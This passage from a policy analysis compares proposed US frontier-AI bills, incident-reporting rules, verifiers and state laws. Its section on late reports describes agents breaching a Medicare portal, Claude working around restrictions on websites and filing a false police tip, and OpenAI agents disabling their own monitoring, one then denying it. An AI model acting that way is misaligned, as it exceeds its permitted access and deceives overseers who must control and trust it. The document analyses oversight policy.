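|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers of superintelligence or "precursor" systems |
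| What | Take part in government tests; hand over code, data and weights on request | Report on new models, and on serious incidents within 15 days | Report on new models, and on serious incidents within 72 hours | Stop building the banned systems |
| Agency | Energy Department | CAISI, in Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
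| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | Criminal, according to *Reason* |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would forbid a company to release a model unless it takes part in the Energy Department's testing program, but the model wouldn't have to pass. If the testers found that a model could help build a biological weapon, they would send the developer a report and recommend safeguards, and the developer could release the model anyway. The bill therefore wouldn't require a license, but it would give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing.

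The bill would also require less reporting than its broad definition of an "adverse AI incident" suggests. A developer would have to provide information when the department asked, but would have no separate duty to report an accident. The definition, which includes a model operating beyond the scope its developer intended, is used to describe what the tests should look for.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much more detailed. It sorts developers into three tiers, with each tier adding to the duties of the one before:

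| Tier | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register with Commerce; publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarize the risks of using its own models internally, normally every three months |
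| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the top tier has roughly five companies. These companies' verifiers would send each report to Commerce and the company at the same time. This would fix one of the main weaknesses of the September accord, under which an auditor's findings might reach only the company's board.

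Very large developers would still choose their own verifiers, though the verifiers would need to show Commerce that they were independent of the AI industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a better long-term arrangement, in which the government assigns a verifier for each kind of risk. It also proposes requiring developers to report quarterly on how far AI is automating their research, which could warn officials that a company's models were about to improve quickly.

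The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such an order would at least be based on a published standard, unlike the letter Commerce used to restrict Fable in June.

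Both bills would make it hard for officials to lower the threshold of 10^26 training operations, which is a serious flaw. The Energy Department could change the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the law would cover fewer dangerous models as training became more efficient.

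### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals has become law. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

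The Great American AI Act remains a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In June, the House Science Committee passed a separate Obernolte bill, which would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees last summer had reached the House floor as of September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

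All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Improving the voluntary system

Congress may not act soon, so the Federation of American Scientists looked for ways to improve the June 2026 order. Its October proposals start from the fact that the NSA director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, nobody outside the agency can catch it.

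The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

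It also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get new models early. A regional hospital network or water company could then see whether it qualified.

Both changes would cost little compared with creating a new agency. The assessors would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but not of the Pentagon, which funds many of these centers and also contains the NSA. They would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the military. Neither proposal would address a developer that refuses to take part.

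### Reports that came late

The incidents of 2026 are a good test of voluntary reporting, because AI companies decided for themselves what to disclose about their models' misbehavior. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

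Anthropic disclosed similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police staff or software marked it as spam, so it probably did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

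These disclosures partly support the voluntary approach. Both companies published embarrassing details that no American law clearly required them to reveal, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But the companies chose when to disclose, and the people whose systems the models had entered waited for months.

A law might have helped less than its supporters expect. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the deadline would not have made Anthropic notice the false tip any sooner. The bill also covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident":

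- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The false tip fits none of these categories well, and Haiku 4.5 is probably too small to be a frontier model. The Medicare breach might count as a loss of control, but the bill's definitions don't cover that term. OpenAI could argue that an agent had misused its access while remaining under control. In October, OpenAI also described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). That seems to fit the fourth category, but OpenAI said the behavior might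 be "benign" over-persistence, which would mean that it had not increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report may be part of the reason.

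American lawmakers could avoid much of this with a simpler trigger, requiring a developer to report whenever one of its models enters an outside system without permission, regardless of the model's size or the amount of damage. The developer should also have to tell the system's owner, since the FRONTIER Act's incident reports would go to Commerce and, in emergencies, to the police. Companies would report some trivial cases, but an incident such as a false tip to a murder inquiry can become serious if no one discovers it in time.

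### A warning that came early

The companies behaved very differently when their models found a weakness in somebody else's work. On December 5, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods.

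The early warning gave officials time to act. On December 2, three days before the public announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

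This is the best evidence from 2026 for voluntary cooperation, but Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to contact the federal government. The discovery made their models look impressive, no company could replace the world's encryption alone, and both companies rely on the same cryptography. A developer whose agent has just broken into a government website would have none of these reasons to report it.

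The FRONTIER Act would not clearly have required the warning. Finding a mathematical weakness is not one of the four kinds of incident. A large developer might have mentioned it in its next summary of internal risks, but that could have been almost three months away. Any reporting law should therefore let companies make a quick, confidential phone call, and not punish them for calling before they fill in the form.

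### Could an agency use the reports?

Critics can reasonably ask who would read all this. The number of routine reports is manageable. Commerce estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. If all 15 counted as large developers under the FRONTIER Act, and five of them as very large, the Under Secretary would receive about 70 routine risk summaries and verifiers' reports a year:

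15 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 70

A few people could read the reports, but checking whether they are true takes engineers who could earn far more at the companies they are checking. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a partial solution, which would let CAISI pay experts above the normal federal scale and authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would more than cover the $84 million that IFP thought CAISI might need, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

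Compulsory testing is particularly vulnerable to a shortage of staff. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up classified tests for every model above the threshold, but it authorizes no money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a different proposal, noted that a deadline would let developers release their models if CAISI hadn't finished testing them. A small, overworked CAISI would then have hardly any effect. Without a deadline, it would delay every product.

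The FRONTIER Act shifts much of the work to private verifiers, but the first assessment could easily be eighteen months away. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier got its license. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the work itself at first, because there is no established market of independent AI auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. Using government assessors seems right for the first few years, provided Congress pays for them.

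### Would the reports be safe?

A government office holding every frontier company's secrets would attract foreign spies. How much they could steal would depend on what the law allows the office to collect. The Energy Department has long guarded nuclear secrets, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let it demand a model's complete weights, source code and training data. A thief who broke in once could then copy several companies' best models.

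An incident report under the FRONTIER Act would be far less useful to a thief. It would include the date, the reason the incident was serious, and whether the company was using the model internally. Commerce could ask for more by regulation, but would have to limit access to staff who needed the information. The bill would also let a large developer require its annual auditor to read sensitive documents on the company's premises, without taking copies. Government testers could work in much the same way, without moving the weights.

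Some reports would still describe unfixed weaknesses, and no agency can guarantee that those reports will stay secret. But a company's own security may be worse than the government's, and officials can't help fix weaknesses they don't know about.

### Would the duties favor large companies?

Lawyers and auditors take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte answers that the FRONTIER Act ties its heavier duties to large investments in AI, so smaller companies can concentrate on building their products. That is a fair reply for the FRONTIER Act, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no exemption for small companies. If Ostrander substantially modified a powerful open model and sold the result without joining the testing program, it would face the same minimum fine as OpenAI, which would be $30 million for thirty days.

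The FRONTIER Act would still exempt rich companies with little revenue from the duties of its large tier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* complained that the Great American AI Act measured size only by revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could avoid the heavier duties. The post credits the FRONTIER Act with fixing this by counting spending, but the large tier requires both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would need no safety framework or auditor, and if it never released a model, it would publish no reports on models. Congress could close the gap by making either test sufficient and setting the spending threshold above what ordinary start-ups spend.

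The voluntary system also favors large companies, because the biggest developers saw a draft of the secret August framework, while many smaller ones still don't know its rules. With a published law, all developers would at least know what they had to do.

### Don't the states already require this?

Several states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover cybersecurity for unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains that developers must also publish a report before releasing a new model, including the results of their tests for catastrophic risks. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

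Most leading American developers are based in California or do business there, so they can't easily avoid these laws. The federal bills would therefore create fewer new duties than they seem to, and the companies already have much of what they would need to comply. But California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no intelligence agency to help it judge whether a foreign government is behind a theft of model weights. The law also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would not have qualified on that ground.

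The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. The Great American AI Act would block state laws aimed specifically at AI development for three years, but let states regulate how people use AI. One safety group objected that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would override new state requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports, but not state protections for consumers or minors, according to BillTrack50's summary.

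Companies would benefit from having one set of forms instead of several, and Commerce would see incidents from every state. The FRONTIER Act also lets state attorneys general receive the incident reports and sue developers that break the rules, so states would not have to rely entirely on the federal government. But developers could temporarily have fewer duties than they do today if Congress overrode the state laws immediately and Commerce missed its 180-day deadline for writing the federal rules. Commerce missed the six-month deadline in the 2021 cloud order. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
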